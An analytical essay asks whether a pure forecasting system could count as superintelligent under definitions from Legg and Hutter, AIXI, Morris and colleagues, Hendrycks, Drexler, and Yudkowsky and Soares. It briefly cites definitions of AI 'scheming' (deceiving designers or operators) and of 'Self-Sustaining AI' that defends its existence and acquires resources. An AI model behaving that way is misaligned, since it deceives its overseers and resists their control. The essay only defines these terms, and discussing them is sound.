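A narrow system such as the chess computer Deep Blue scores badly, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue is useless nearly everywhere else. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Claims about how the test case would score therefore have to rest on argument rather than measurement.

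### Intelligence without an objective

Before introducing the reward, Legg and Hutter consider whether an agent without any objective could be intelligent. They allow that it might be, in an abstract sense, but say that its intelligence would be "unobservable and, more importantly, of no practical consequence". They say the kind of intelligence that interests them appears only when an agent actively pursues an objective.

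This is true of a system that never outputs anything. Nobody could tell a sealed box of perfect election forecasts from an empty one. But the test case answers questions, and people can grade its answers with a proper scoring rule. Ten thousand graded answers would provide very strong evidence of its accuracy. That accuracy could also have practical consequences, since a harbor master who reads that a storm is 90 percent likely can keep ships in port.

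Legg and Hutter seem to confuse having no objective with having no output. They might reply that whoever scores the forecasts has given the system an objective, but the system has one only in the sense that a barometer does, as a standard by which people judge it. Legg and Hutter's formula requires no stronger kind of objective. According to *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), the definition requires only that the agent can produce output and receive input that includes a reward signal. A pure predictor can receive a reward signal as one more piece of data.

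### How a forecast earns reward

The main example in *Universal Intelligence* is a forecasting task. In each round of the Two Coins Game, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. A correct guess wins both coins and a wrong one wins nothing. With fair coins, one head has a probability of 1/2 and the other two results have 1/4 each. Always guessing one head therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, twice as much as always guessing zero or two. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count will eventually notice and may change the guess. In the language of the framework the guess is an action and the money is a reward, so accuracy becomes a goal. (Strictly, the payments would have to shrink from round to round to keep the total below 1.)

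The framework can also handle probability forecasts. The actions could be the 101 reports 0.00, 0.01 and so on up to 1.00, and the reward could be 1 minus Brier's squared penalty, again shrinking over time. Honest reports would still get the highest reward on average. The logarithmic score would need adjusting because it has no lower limit, and the framework's rewards can't fall below 0.

Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), defines sequence prediction problems as a type of passive environment. In a passive environment, the agent's actions may affect its reward but don't affect what it observes next. In a sequence prediction problem, each reward also depends only on the latest action and the observation that follows it. In one of Legg's examples, the agent guesses the digits of pi in order and receives less reward the further a guess is from the true digit. A system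 can earn reward for accurate predictions in such environments even if it doesn't want the reward.

However, accurate prediction doesn't increase an agent's reward in environments where reward doesn't depend on it. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that always gives the maximum reward, whatever the agent does. An excellent predictor gets no more reward there than a system that does nothing.

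Some environments even penalize accuracy. Suppose someone reverses the Two Coins Game so that the player wins a dollar for each wrong guess. A player who wants the money will soon learn to guess zero heads, which is wrong three times in four and so earns an average of 75 cents a round. A pure predictor will keep naming the most likely result and average only 50 cents, because its answers depend on the evidence and not on the payoffs. Reversing the game takes only one small change to its program, so the reversed game's weight is probably not much lower than the original's. Over the full range of environments, the formula favors systems that behave as if they wanted reward, whether or not they want anything.

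### A predictor against a planner

How much this counts against a predictor depends on how the environments are weighted. A toy example with three environments and two systems shows how. Environments A and B each display a sequence of digits and reward correct guesses of the next one, but B's sequence is harder to predict. Environment C is a playground slide Legg and Hutter use to show why an agent may need to look ahead.

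An agent at the bottom of the slide can rest, which earns 2^(−k−4) in cycle k, or climb, which earns nothing. An agent at the top slides down whatever it does, and earns 2^(−k). Resting forever earns 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 and so on, which adds up to 1/16. Climbing at every opportunity earns 1/4 in the second cycle, 1/16 in the fourth and so on, which adds up to 1/3.

In this example, the predictor guesses slightly better than the planner, but on the slide the predictor rests by default and the planner climbs. The scores in A and B and all the weights are invented, while the values for C follow from the slide's rules.

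| | Predictor | Planner | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: easy sequence | 1 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| B: harder sequence | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| C: slide | 1/16 | 1/3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Score on machine 1 | 0.370 | 0.367 | | |
| Score on machine 2 | 0.253 | 0.296 | | |

On machine 1, the predictor scores 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 1/16, or about 0.370, slightly more than the planner. On machine 2, the weights of A and C are swapped and the planner scores well above the predictor, although neither system has changed. A weight of 1/4 corresponds to a two-bit program and a weight of 1/8 to a three-bit program, so the order reverses on a reference machine where the shortest program for A is one bit longer and the shortest program for C is one bit shorter.

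The predictor's score of 1/16 on the slide also depends on the convention that the environment treats its output as resting. If the output counted as climbing, the predictor would climb whenever it was at the bottom, slide down, and earn the full 1/3 without any plan. It would then lead on both machines, by 0.404 to 0.367 and by 0.321 to 0.296. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of consequence. They say they don't care whether a system "looks intelligent on the inside", and they would give full credit to an impossibly large table of stored answers. This kind of luck should matter less over many environments, since a default that helps in one will hurt in another.

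### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. They point out that if one machine can simulate another by running a translation program, no environment's complexity rises by more than the length of that program. They expect this length to be small for reasonable machines. But each bit of change in complexity doubles or halves an environment's weight, so even a ten-bit translation program could change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

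They also expect the choice of reference machine to matter little for highly intelligent machines that can handle many kinds of environment. This is plausible when one system does better nearly everywhere, since no choice of weights can rank it below a rival that it beats in every environment. But the test case would beat a typical planner at prediction and lose to it wherever actions have later effects, so its rank depends on how much weight the reference machine gives to each kind of environment. The formula therefore can't show whether prediction matters more than control until someone chooses a reference machine, and that choice may already determine the answer.

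Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a much stronger result for a slightly broader version of the score, and they call that score "entirely subjective". For any rule that a computer can follow, they construct a reference machine that gives most of the weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. With a suitable choice of such a machine, the rule's score can be brought as close to the maximum as desired. "Do nothing" is such a rule, so under some reference machine it is almost the most intelligent policy possible. The same is true of the test case if a computer can run it.

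Leike and Hutter say people should regard such machines as unnatural, but they also report that an attempt to identify the natural ones had failed. The toy example may be more worrying in practice, because its two machines differ very little and neither is designed to favor or disadvantage a particular system.

 

On an ordinary reference machine, the test case would probably not score far above people. Its advantage is in complicated subjects such as elections and bank failures, but the simplest environments each count the most toward the score, and people already predict well in those. A person who tried the slide would also soon learn to climb it. Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know how high humans would score, so the comparison is uncertain.

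### Passive and active environments

Legg and Hutter place their measure in a small table alongside three related ideas:

| | Passive environments | Active environments |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal system | Solomonoff induction | AIXI |
| Way to measure a system | C-Test | Legg-Hutter score |

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, is an ideal method for predicting sequences. It considers every computable process that might be producing the sequence and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−K). It then multiplies each weight by the probability that the process gave to the data so far, and forecasts with the weighted average of the processes' predictions.

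Suppose there were only two candidates, "always zero" with weight 1/4 and "fair coin" with weight 1/8. After three zeros their weights are 1/4 and 1/64, a ratio of 16 to 1. The forecast for another zero is therefore (16 × 1 + 1 × 0.5)/17, or about 0.97. If a one appears instead, "always zero" is ruled out and the forecast falls to 0.5.

Legg presents Solomonoff's proof that this method learns very fast. The expected squared difference between the method's forecast and the true probability at each step, summed over the whole infinite sequence, is at most (ln 2)/2 × K(μ), or about 0.35 times the complexity of the true process. For a process with a 100-bit description, the sum is at most about 35. No computer can run the method exactly, but it fits the definition of a pure predictor.

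The C-Test, by José Hernández-Orallo, measures a similar ability with puzzles like those in IQ tests. One item asks what follows a, d, g, j (the answer is m). A harder one asks what follows a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which alternates between two sequences (the answer is g). Each item has a complexity rating based on a computable version of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time. Each also has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, which makes the results less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter call the results from human test-takers intuitively reasonable.

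Compression tests also measure prediction. Matthew Mahoney proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with a test of how far a program can compress text. A good compressor uses −log₂(p) bits for a character it gave probability p, so likely characters take fewer bits than unlikely ones. The compressed file's size in bits is therefore the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. In 2007, Legg and Hutter estimated that the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English and people about 1. They argued that extremely good compression of dialogue implies the ability to pass a Turing test, but doubted that a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose AI.

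### AIXI as a predictor with a search added

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, and Legg calls it a theoretical model of a super intelligent agent. Hutter (2007) builds it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* by combining Solomonoff induction with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions whose effects unfold over time.

The first step is to make the forecasts depend on actions. Given the history and a possible action, the extended predictor returns a probability for each observation and reward that might follow. It now applies the same weights as before to environments. This part is still a pure predictor because it chooses no actions.

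The second step is a search. For an agent that looks two cycles ahead, the value of a first action a is

Σ P(x₁ | a) × [r₁ + max over b of Σ P(x₂ | a, x₁, b) × r₂]

Here x₁ and x₂ are what the agent might observe in the two cycles, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards they include, and b is the second action. The predictor supplies every probability P. The search takes the "max", which assumes the agent will choose its second action well, and then picks the first action with the highest value. On the slide, resting twice is worth 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, and climbing is worth 0 + 1/4, so the search chooses to climb. AIXI does the same over its whole future, with unlimited computing power.

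AIXI pursues goals through its search, and removing the search leaves a predictor. Combining a real predictor with a planning loop, a simple outer program that searches over the predictor's forecasts, gives the same structure.

Searching over future actions adds almost nothing in a sequence prediction problem. The current guess can't change later observations or rewards, so the best action is the one with the highest expected reward now. Looking further ahead can do harm. Leike and Hutter describe a reference machine on which AIXI predicts only a third of the digits in a binary sequence correctly, worse than guessing at random, because it assigns high probability to losing all future rewards if it departs from a bad rule. A version that looks only one cycle ahead doesn't have this problem.

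Learning is also much harder for an agent that must act. Legg imagines about a million buttons, only one of which gives a reward. The position of the right button takes about 20 bits to write down, and for predicting a sequence of that complexity, Solomonoff's bound on the total squared error is about 7. An agent that has to find the button by pressing would need about half a million attempts on average. Someone who saw another person press the right button would know the answer immediately.

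In another of his examples, an agent must choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to endless reward and the other to none, and cannot go back. No general agent can be sure of choosing well, however good it is at learning. A wrong forecast in a passive environment has no such lasting effect.

### Whether prediction alone could define intelligence

The passive column suggests a rival definition of intelligence as the ability to predict sequences of every kind, including very complex ones. The test case would be superintelligent by that definition, since sequences are among the subjects on which it outpredicts everyone. The definition also depends less on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter note that changing the machine changes the number of errors Solomonoff induction makes only by a constant, whereas AIXI has no comparable guarantee. The constant can matter over a short sequence,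 but not in the long run.

Legg and Hutter object that the C-Test is static and limited to passive environments. They make the same complaint about a test by W. D. Smith, in which an algorithm sets problems and scores the answers. They add that success in the real world requires being "more than an insightful spectator". They are clearly right about success, as the slide and button examples show. But this counts against the rival definition only if intelligence means success, which is the point in dispute. A seismologist who predicted every earthquake but never persuaded anyone to evacuate would be ineffective, though few people would call her unintelligent.

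Legg and Hutter's evidence that intelligence means success is the ten definitions they began with. But they grouped those definitions because they shared a similar perspective, and they discuss others that don't mention success. One psychologist defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, and another as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". Legg and Hutter ask whether the second definition would make a library intelligent, and reply that knowledge must be of use for some purpose. The library is a good objection to counting stored facts, but a weaker one to the test case, which can answer questions that no book has answered and whose answers are useful to whoever asks.

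Generality is a better argument for their measure. Every sequence prediction problem with bounded rewards is one of their environments, so the measure covers prediction and much else. Researchers who want to compare a fly with a robot also need a test based on actions, because a fly can't report probabilities. But a broader measure isn't always a better measure of the ability in question, just as the world's best high jumper could finish last in a decathlon even though it includes the high jump.

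Hutter argues that most, if not all, known facets of intelligence can be formulated as maximizing some quantity, so it is enough to study goal-driven AI. This may be a good reason to use the mathematics of goals, but it doesn't show that every intelligent system has goals, since one can also describe a pure predictor as maximizing its score.

Chen (2026) criticizes the rival definition more sympathetically in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, which compares six definitions by their resemblance to the ordinary concept, exactness, usefulness to science and simplicity. Chen finds that predictive ability explains a great deal and is practical to test, but doesn't explain how predictions relate to behavior and benefit. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately together with the ability to benefit from the predictions.

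The test case has the first ability, but it is unclear what would count as having the second. A pure predictor has nothing at stake, so it can't benefit from its forecasts, though its users can benefit greatly. If their gains count, the test case might qualify under Chen's definition too, but then part of its intelligence would depend on who was using it.

The rival definition is therefore coherent, and the remark about spectators doesn't refute it. The active measure better indicates what a system could accomplish by itself, while the passive one better indicates how well it understands what it observes. The passive measure does assume that forecasts don't affect the world. Legg gives the movement of the planets and the stock market as examples of passive prediction, provided that the predictor isn't wealthy enough to influence the market. But a forecaster known to be better than everyone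 else could move share prices just by publishing its forecasts.

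## Definitions by performance on tasks

Nobody can calculate a system's Legg-Hutter score, so a laboratory cannot use it to measure its progress. Most recent definitions are instead capability-based, meaning that they specify which tasks a system must be able to do and how well, regardless of its motives or inner workings. Many of them define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human ability across the board, and put superintelligence further along the same scale. METR's *AGI*, a note by an organization that evaluates AI systems, gives the common definition as a system that would match or exceed people "across the vast majority of cognitive tasks".

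Definitions like this don't mention goals, but nearly all of them still exclude a system that only predicts, because most cognitive tasks require an output other than a probability.

### Performance on one scale, autonomy on another

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, and generality is the range of tasks it does that well. Legg co-wrote the paper, but this scheme has no formula and no reward.

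| Level | Performance required | Narrow system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | Better than 100 percent of humans | AlphaFold |

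A system is an artificial superintelligence if it performs at a superhuman level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is superhuman but narrow. A system that only predicts can therefore reach the superhuman level, but it is unclear whether such a system can also be general.

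Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, which describes how people use a system. It runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. The relevant level for a system that only predicts would be consultant, where AI plays a substantive role "but only when invoked by a human". Morris and colleagues expect superintelligence to make full autonomy practical, but people could still choose less of it, and they conclude that AGI is "not necessarily synonymous with autonomy". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, rates the Morris scheme highly for stating exactly what role autonomy plays.

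Waiting to be asked therefore doesn't count against the test case, but its narrow range of outputs does. Morris and colleagues write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system isn't an AGI at a given level. They would allow a few unusual failures, but the test case can't write a short essay or a simple program, and it would fail far too many tasks like these. It would also be uneven at what they call metacognitive tasks, which involve managing one's own thinking. It could judge extremely well how likely an answer is to be right, but it couldn't ask a person for help.

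The paper also lists skills that no human has but a superintelligence might. One is "oracular abilities", such as making high-quality predictions from large volumes of data. In this scheme, a superintelligence might have extraordinary forecasting in addition to the ordinary range of skills, not as a replacement for them.

### Lists of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that equals or surpasses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its tasks come from the tests that psychologists use on people. They cover ten broad abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by how scores on different tests rise and fall together. Each ability is worth ten points, and a score of 100 means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

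One item on the list, planning, mentions goals. It is worth a single point and is defined as "devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal". In the sample question, a traveler has 14 days for London, Bucharest and Reykjavik, must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and can fly directly only to and from London. An examiner could list the six possible orders of the cities and ask the test case how likely each is to satisfy the conditions, and it would rate Reykjavik, London, Bucharest the most likely. So even the planning item doesn't exclude a pure predictor when there are few possible plans.

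The items that exclude it require outputs the examiner can't list in advance. They are producing ideas quickly (6 points), transcribing speech (4), writing (3), making images and videos (3), speaking in a natural voice (3), writing speed (1) and moving a mouse pointer (1). These items total 21 points, so the test case could score at most 79, even with generous examiners. If it kept no memory between questions, it would also lose the 10 points for long-term memory storage. It would still score higher than GPT-5, but it wouldn't be an AGI.

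Hendrycks and colleagues adopt Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so whether the test case qualifies again depends on what counts as a domain. If domains are subjects, the test case is a superintelligence but not an AGI. This is consistent, but most readers probably assume that every superintelligence is at least an AGI. The paper uses other terms for autonomous systems. "Self-Sustaining AI", for example, can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and "Recursive AI" can carry out all of AI research without human input.

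Google DeepMind's later framework gives goals a larger role. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten mental faculties and propose comparing a system's performance on each with that of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Although they say they care about what a system accomplishes and not how, one of the ten faculties is executive function, which covers planning and the ability "to set and maintain goals to organize and direct action".

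This framework treats goal pursuit as one more capability. A system could pass by keeping to whatever goal the tester gave it, and separate tests cover what it tends to do unprompted. But it would have to choose outputs for their consequences, at least during the test, and a pure predictor never does. Burnell and colleagues set no threshold for superintelligence, but they say that a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty would probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. A pure predictor would fail on executive function by design, however well it did on reasoning. Legg is an author here too, so one group of colleagues went from excluding autonomy from the scale to including goal-setting within three years.

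### Beating everyone, or a whole field for ten years

The definition with the most public support comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 71,000 people have signed. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and strong public support. Its introduction describes superintelligence as something that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) shortened this to AI "vastly more capable than humans", omitting the reference to cognitive tasks.

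Neither version mentions goals. The test case isn't a superintelligence under the Statement's wording, which requires performance on "essentially all cognitive tasks". It might be one under Bloomberg Law's paraphrase, which doesn't specify what the system must be capable of. The Statement also contrasts superintelligence with "innovative AI tools", which it describes favorably. A forecaster that waits for questions seems closer to a tool, so the signatories probably didn't have the test case in mind.

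Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set a much higher bar. They require "superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity". Because this definition names tasks as well as domains, the test case can't qualify just by covering every subject, as it could on one reading of Bostrom's definition. They take the general idea from the Legg-Hutter score but don't apply it literally.

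They also compare the system with an unusual group of humans: tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. The system must reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could first build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

The test case might lose even on some forecasting questions because the human group has ten years. Suppose the question is whether a certain alloy will crack after a million bends. Ten thousand engineers with ten years can make the alloy, bend it a million times and report what happened. The test case has to answer from the data people give it. Even if it is more accurate than any group with the same data, it could lose to a group that can collect more. Genewein and colleagues don't discuss this kind of case, but a comparison with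 people who can run experiments favors systems that can run them too.

Genewein and colleagues considered a definition based on human obsolescence, by which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it makes almost no difference to what it can do. A system that only predicts falls far short of this definition, because it does nothing without people to ask it questions and act on its answers. Genewein and colleagues rejected the definition for other reasons, including that it might be too demanding, since people can use AI to extend their own abilities.

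### Definitions that mention autonomy

The best-known definition of AGI that mentions autonomy is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, *Unsocial Intelligence*, 2024). The words "highly autonomous" exclude the test case, a predictor that does nothing until someone asks. They would arguably also exclude a system that designed bridges and wrote contracts only on request, even if its work was better than anyone's.

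Autonomy is not quite the same as pursuing goals. A program that forecasts every election on Earth each morning without being told to would be autonomous in one sense, but it wouldn't choose its forecasts for their effects. It would still fail the charter's other requirement, because forecasting is a small part of economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues match the charter to their "Exceptional" level of performance without mentioning its autonomy requirement, which suggests they consider the work requirement the main part of the definition.

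The idea predates OpenAI. Burnell and colleagues trace the use of "artificial general intelligence" as a book title to a volume whose definition included "autonomous self-control" as well as problem-solving. In 1997, Mark Gubrud independently defined the term as covering systems "usable" wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. A tool could meet Gubrud's definition, so the two earliest definitions differed on whether a system must be autonomous.

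The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Congress in September 2025, would create a federal program for testing advanced AI. Its opening refers to progress toward "human-level capabilities in virtually all domains", a standard based on performance, not motives. The bill separately defines "scheming behavior" as behavior by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators. A pure predictor can't scheme, because deceiving people means choosing an answer for its effect on them. Whether it meets the capability standard depends on what counts as a domain.

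Sanders and Casar's bill is the most likely of these texts to cover the test case. Its broader clause requires only a broad range of "domains or tasks", rather than virtually all, and the word "or" means that domains alone could be enough.

### When the test is a finished job

Like the time horizon, the Remote Labor Index requires a system to act, though its definition does not mention action. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In the first tests, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects.

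The test case would score zero. If a client wanted a product video, the system could estimate how likely the client was to accept a given video, perhaps better than the client could, but the index gives credit only for producing one. An agent that delivered one acceptable project would rank above even the most accurate forecaster.

Other proposals have the same effect. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a test by Mustafa Suleyman in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within several months. The test case might predict better than any investor which shares would rise, but it can't place an order, so it would fail. They also describe an "employment test", which measures the fraction of human jobs that a program can do acceptably, and a test in which a machine must enter an ordinary American home and make coffee.

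Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that no choice among such tests is neutral. They call intelligence a thick concept, meaning that to call something intelligent is both to describe and to praise it, as with "healthy". Choosing which tasks count therefore also means deciding what is worth being good at. This seems right about the test case. An examiner could just as easily set ten thousand questions about next year's events and give credit only for well-calibrated probabilities, and the test case would then beat every freelance agent. The Remote Labor Index is better suited to measuring what work machines can take over than how well they understand the world.

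### Superhuman services without an agent

A single system needn't do all the tasks on these lists. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects that studies of superintelligence usually imagine AI as the mind of a rational agent. He proposes looking instead at how people produce AI systems and what the systems do, which is mostly to provide services by performing tasks. One such service is developing new services. He argues that as AI automates more of AI research, the collection of services could come to perform nearly every task at a superhuman level. In his account, agents would be one kind of product, but AI progress wouldn't depend on them.

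Drexler's example of a safe and potentially superintelligent service is translation. Vast knowledge of the world would help a translator translate better, but it would still only translate. Larger jobs can be divided among several services. To plan a bridge, a city might use one service to propose designs, another to calculate loads and a third to estimate costs, with engineers choosing among the results. Drexler also gives a large role to models that predict what people would approve of. A system that only predicts would fit well among these services, estimating whether each design will stand and whether the public will accept it.

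By a task-based definition, the whole collection of services could be a superintelligence even if no single service was one. It can do listed tasks that the test case cannot, because it includes services that write, draw and design. Drexler argues that these services can have narrow, bounded goals, or none that reach beyond the job. On his view, adding services provides breadth without requiring any system to have particular goals for the world.

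The weak point is how the services are coordinated. In a project that runs for months, someone or something has to notice that the soil survey was wrong and order a new one. If people do this, the services aren't doing the whole task, and if a program does it, that program looks a lot like an agent. Drexler replies that high-level design breaks down into parts that aren't agent-like and that human guidance need not slow the work much, but he says the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behavior need further study. Developers have also built many more agents than he thought worthwhile, as the Remote Labor Index shows. This is stronger evidence against his forecast of what people would build than against his claim about what superhuman services require.

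Drexler also objects that the usual definitions of superintelligence confuse competence with learning. They compare a system with what competent adults can do, while "intelligence" often means the capacity to learn. The test case is defined by competence alone, so it might have stopped learning when its developers finished training it. In that case it would also fail Morris and colleagues' requirement that a general system can learn new skills.

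### "What would an expert write here?"

All these verdicts assume that a predictor can't write contracts or design bridges. A defender of the test case could object that people can restate almost any task as a prediction. Instead of asking for a contract, a lawyer could ask what word an expert would write first, what word would come next, and so on to the end. People can score these predictions against contracts that experts write. A client could restate a freelance project the same way, by asking which key an expert would press next.

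Restating a task as a forecast of an expert's work makes it easier, because an accurate forecast includes the expert's mistakes. If three engineers in ten would get a calculation wrong, an accurate forecast gives wrong answers a total probability of 0.3, and a program that draws its answer from the forecast will be wrong three times in ten. A program that always takes the most likely answer will avoid that mistake but repeat any mistake that most engineers make. Such programs can therefore reach the level of experts in every profession at once, and perhaps work very fast. That might satisfy Hendrycks and colleagues' standard of a well-educated adult, but a system that only matches the best human at each task doesn't outperform all humans.

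A better question can reach higher. The lawyer could ask for the next word given that the finished contract will survive a challenge in court. Suppose an expert would write "reasonable efforts" with probability 0.6 and "best efforts" with probability 0.4, and that the contract would survive with probability 0.5 if it said "reasonable" and 0.9 if it said "best". Then

P("best" | survives) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.36 / 0.66 ≈ 0.55.

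"Best" is now the more likely word. Many small shifts like this would produce a contract more likely to survive than a typical expert's. The predictor still returns only its actual probability estimates, but the lawyer is using them to choose text based on the results that text is likely to have.

This method becomes less reliable the further it goes beyond human work. Nobody can score a forecast of the next word in a contract that is better than any ever written, because no such contract exists. Nor can anyone score an answer to a question that restates Genewein and colleagues' bar, such as what ten thousand experts would conclude after ten years. The test case is superior by definition only where people can score forecasts, so its answers to these questions might be brilliant or worthless.

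The predictor in the test case could not have written the contract alone, because it has no part that picks words from its forecasts or presses keys. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating a system as a whole, including its built-in tools. They admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Under their rule, the score goes to the oracle formed by the predictor and the word-picking program together.

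Morris and colleagues offer the defender a better argument. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" in theory, although it is so awkward to instruct that most people may get only "Competent" results from it. The defender could say that the test case is likewise a general system with a bad interface. The comparison is partly fair, because a word-picking program can be a few lines long and nearly all the skill in the contract comes from the predictor. But unlike DALL-E 2, which does make pictures, the test case doesn't make texts. Restating tasks as predictions shows how little one would have to add to the test case to get an oracle with expert ability in almost everything. A definition that counts only what a system does now would still exclude the test case, whereas Sanders and Casar's bill also counts what developers could "easily" turn a system into.

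## Whether forecasting better than all humans requires steering

Most task-based definitions exclude a system that only predicts, because there are things it can't produce. Yudkowsky and Soares raise a separate possibility, that nobody could build such a system to forecast better than all humans. They think a machine that forecast that well would have to make plans in the process, so it would not be a pure predictor.

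The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines intelligence as "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering the world", as quoted in Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* compares the word "intelligence" to the word "engine". A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but both are engines because they turn another form of energy into motion.

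The book defines superintelligence separately, as AI that exceeds "every human at almost every mental task", as quoted in Lawfare. The sentence before it mentions solving scientific puzzles, inventing technologies and the ability "to plan and strategize and plot". The test case can't do most of these things, so it isn't a superintelligence in the book's sense. But the definition doesn't require a system to have its own aims. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another online supplement to the book, uses "intelligence" to refer to capabilities, not the inner processes behind them. The book makes a separate argument, in its third chapter, that superintelligent machines would pursue ends.

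Reason objects that putting steering into the definition of intelligence assumes what the book has to prove. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a commute without driving the car. But Yudkowsky and Soares are happy for other people to use the word differently, and their case against pure predictors rests on a separate argument about what good forecasting takes, so the objection isn't a serious problem for that case.

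### Why forecasts converge and aims don't

Two forecasters with the same evidence will agree more and more as they improve, because their forecasts have to match the same events. Any system that becomes good at predicting the next picture from a webcam pointed at the sky will expect blue, grey or black, regardless of how it works inside.

Skill at steering doesn't produce the same agreement. Two excellent generals on opposite sides of a war want opposite results, and neither would change sides by becoming a better general. Yudkowsky and Soares connect this with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, anyone whose choices among risky options are consistent behaves as if they had a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and always took the option with the highest average number. (The theorem takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage later derived beliefs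 and preferences together.)

Suppose two ship owners agree that the chance of a dangerous storm is 0.3. Both value a safe delivery at 10 and staying in port at 0, but one values losing the ship at −20 and the other at −50. Sailing is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 to the first owner, who sails, and 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8 to the second, who stays. More weather data could correct their forecast but wouldn't determine how much they should mind losing a ship.

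This asymmetry is why Yudkowsky and Soares think that more computing power and data will tend to fix an AI's mistaken forecasts but not a mistaken aim. It also seems to be a reason to build a pure predictor, since prediction is the part that improves by itself. They reply that a real machine needn't have one module for prediction and another for steering, even if the two are separate in the mathematics.

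Agreement between good forecasters also depends on their having the same information. If forecasters must run experiments to do well, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, two of them might run different experiments and disagree for a long time.

### From better forecasts to experiments

One argument that superhuman forecasting requires steering is that it needs new theories, which need experiments, which need planning. Even a forecaster without a laboratory would have to choose what to think about next.

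The test case only has to forecast better than people, so in some subjects it may not need new theories. Nobody has a good theory of elections or shipping delays, and a machine could forecast them better than people do by reading more and making fewer mistakes with what it read. But the test case has to beat people in every subject, including medicine and materials science, where people do find new theories. A predictor that couldn't keep up with those theories would eventually make worse forecasts than people.

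A theorist can sometimes develop a theory without doing experiments. Johannes Kepler worked out the shape of the planets' orbits largely from observations by Tycho Brahe, who had hoped they would support a different system. But observation alone can't settle some questions. Suppose people who take a certain vitamin catch fewer colds. The vitamin may work, or careful people may be more likely to take vitamins and also to wash their hands. A million medical records could fit both explanations equally well, in which case someone would have to give the vitamin to randomly chosen people to tell which is right.

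Someone therefore has to do experiments, but it needn't be the predictor. People already run a vast number of them and publish the results, and they could give those results to the predictor. The predictor could also help them choose. Suppose two theories of why a battery fails are equally likely, and the predictor gives these chances of failure in two possible tests:

| Test | Chance of failure if theory 1 is true | Chance of failure if theory 2 is true | Expected information |
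|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 bits |
| Vibration | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.03 bits |

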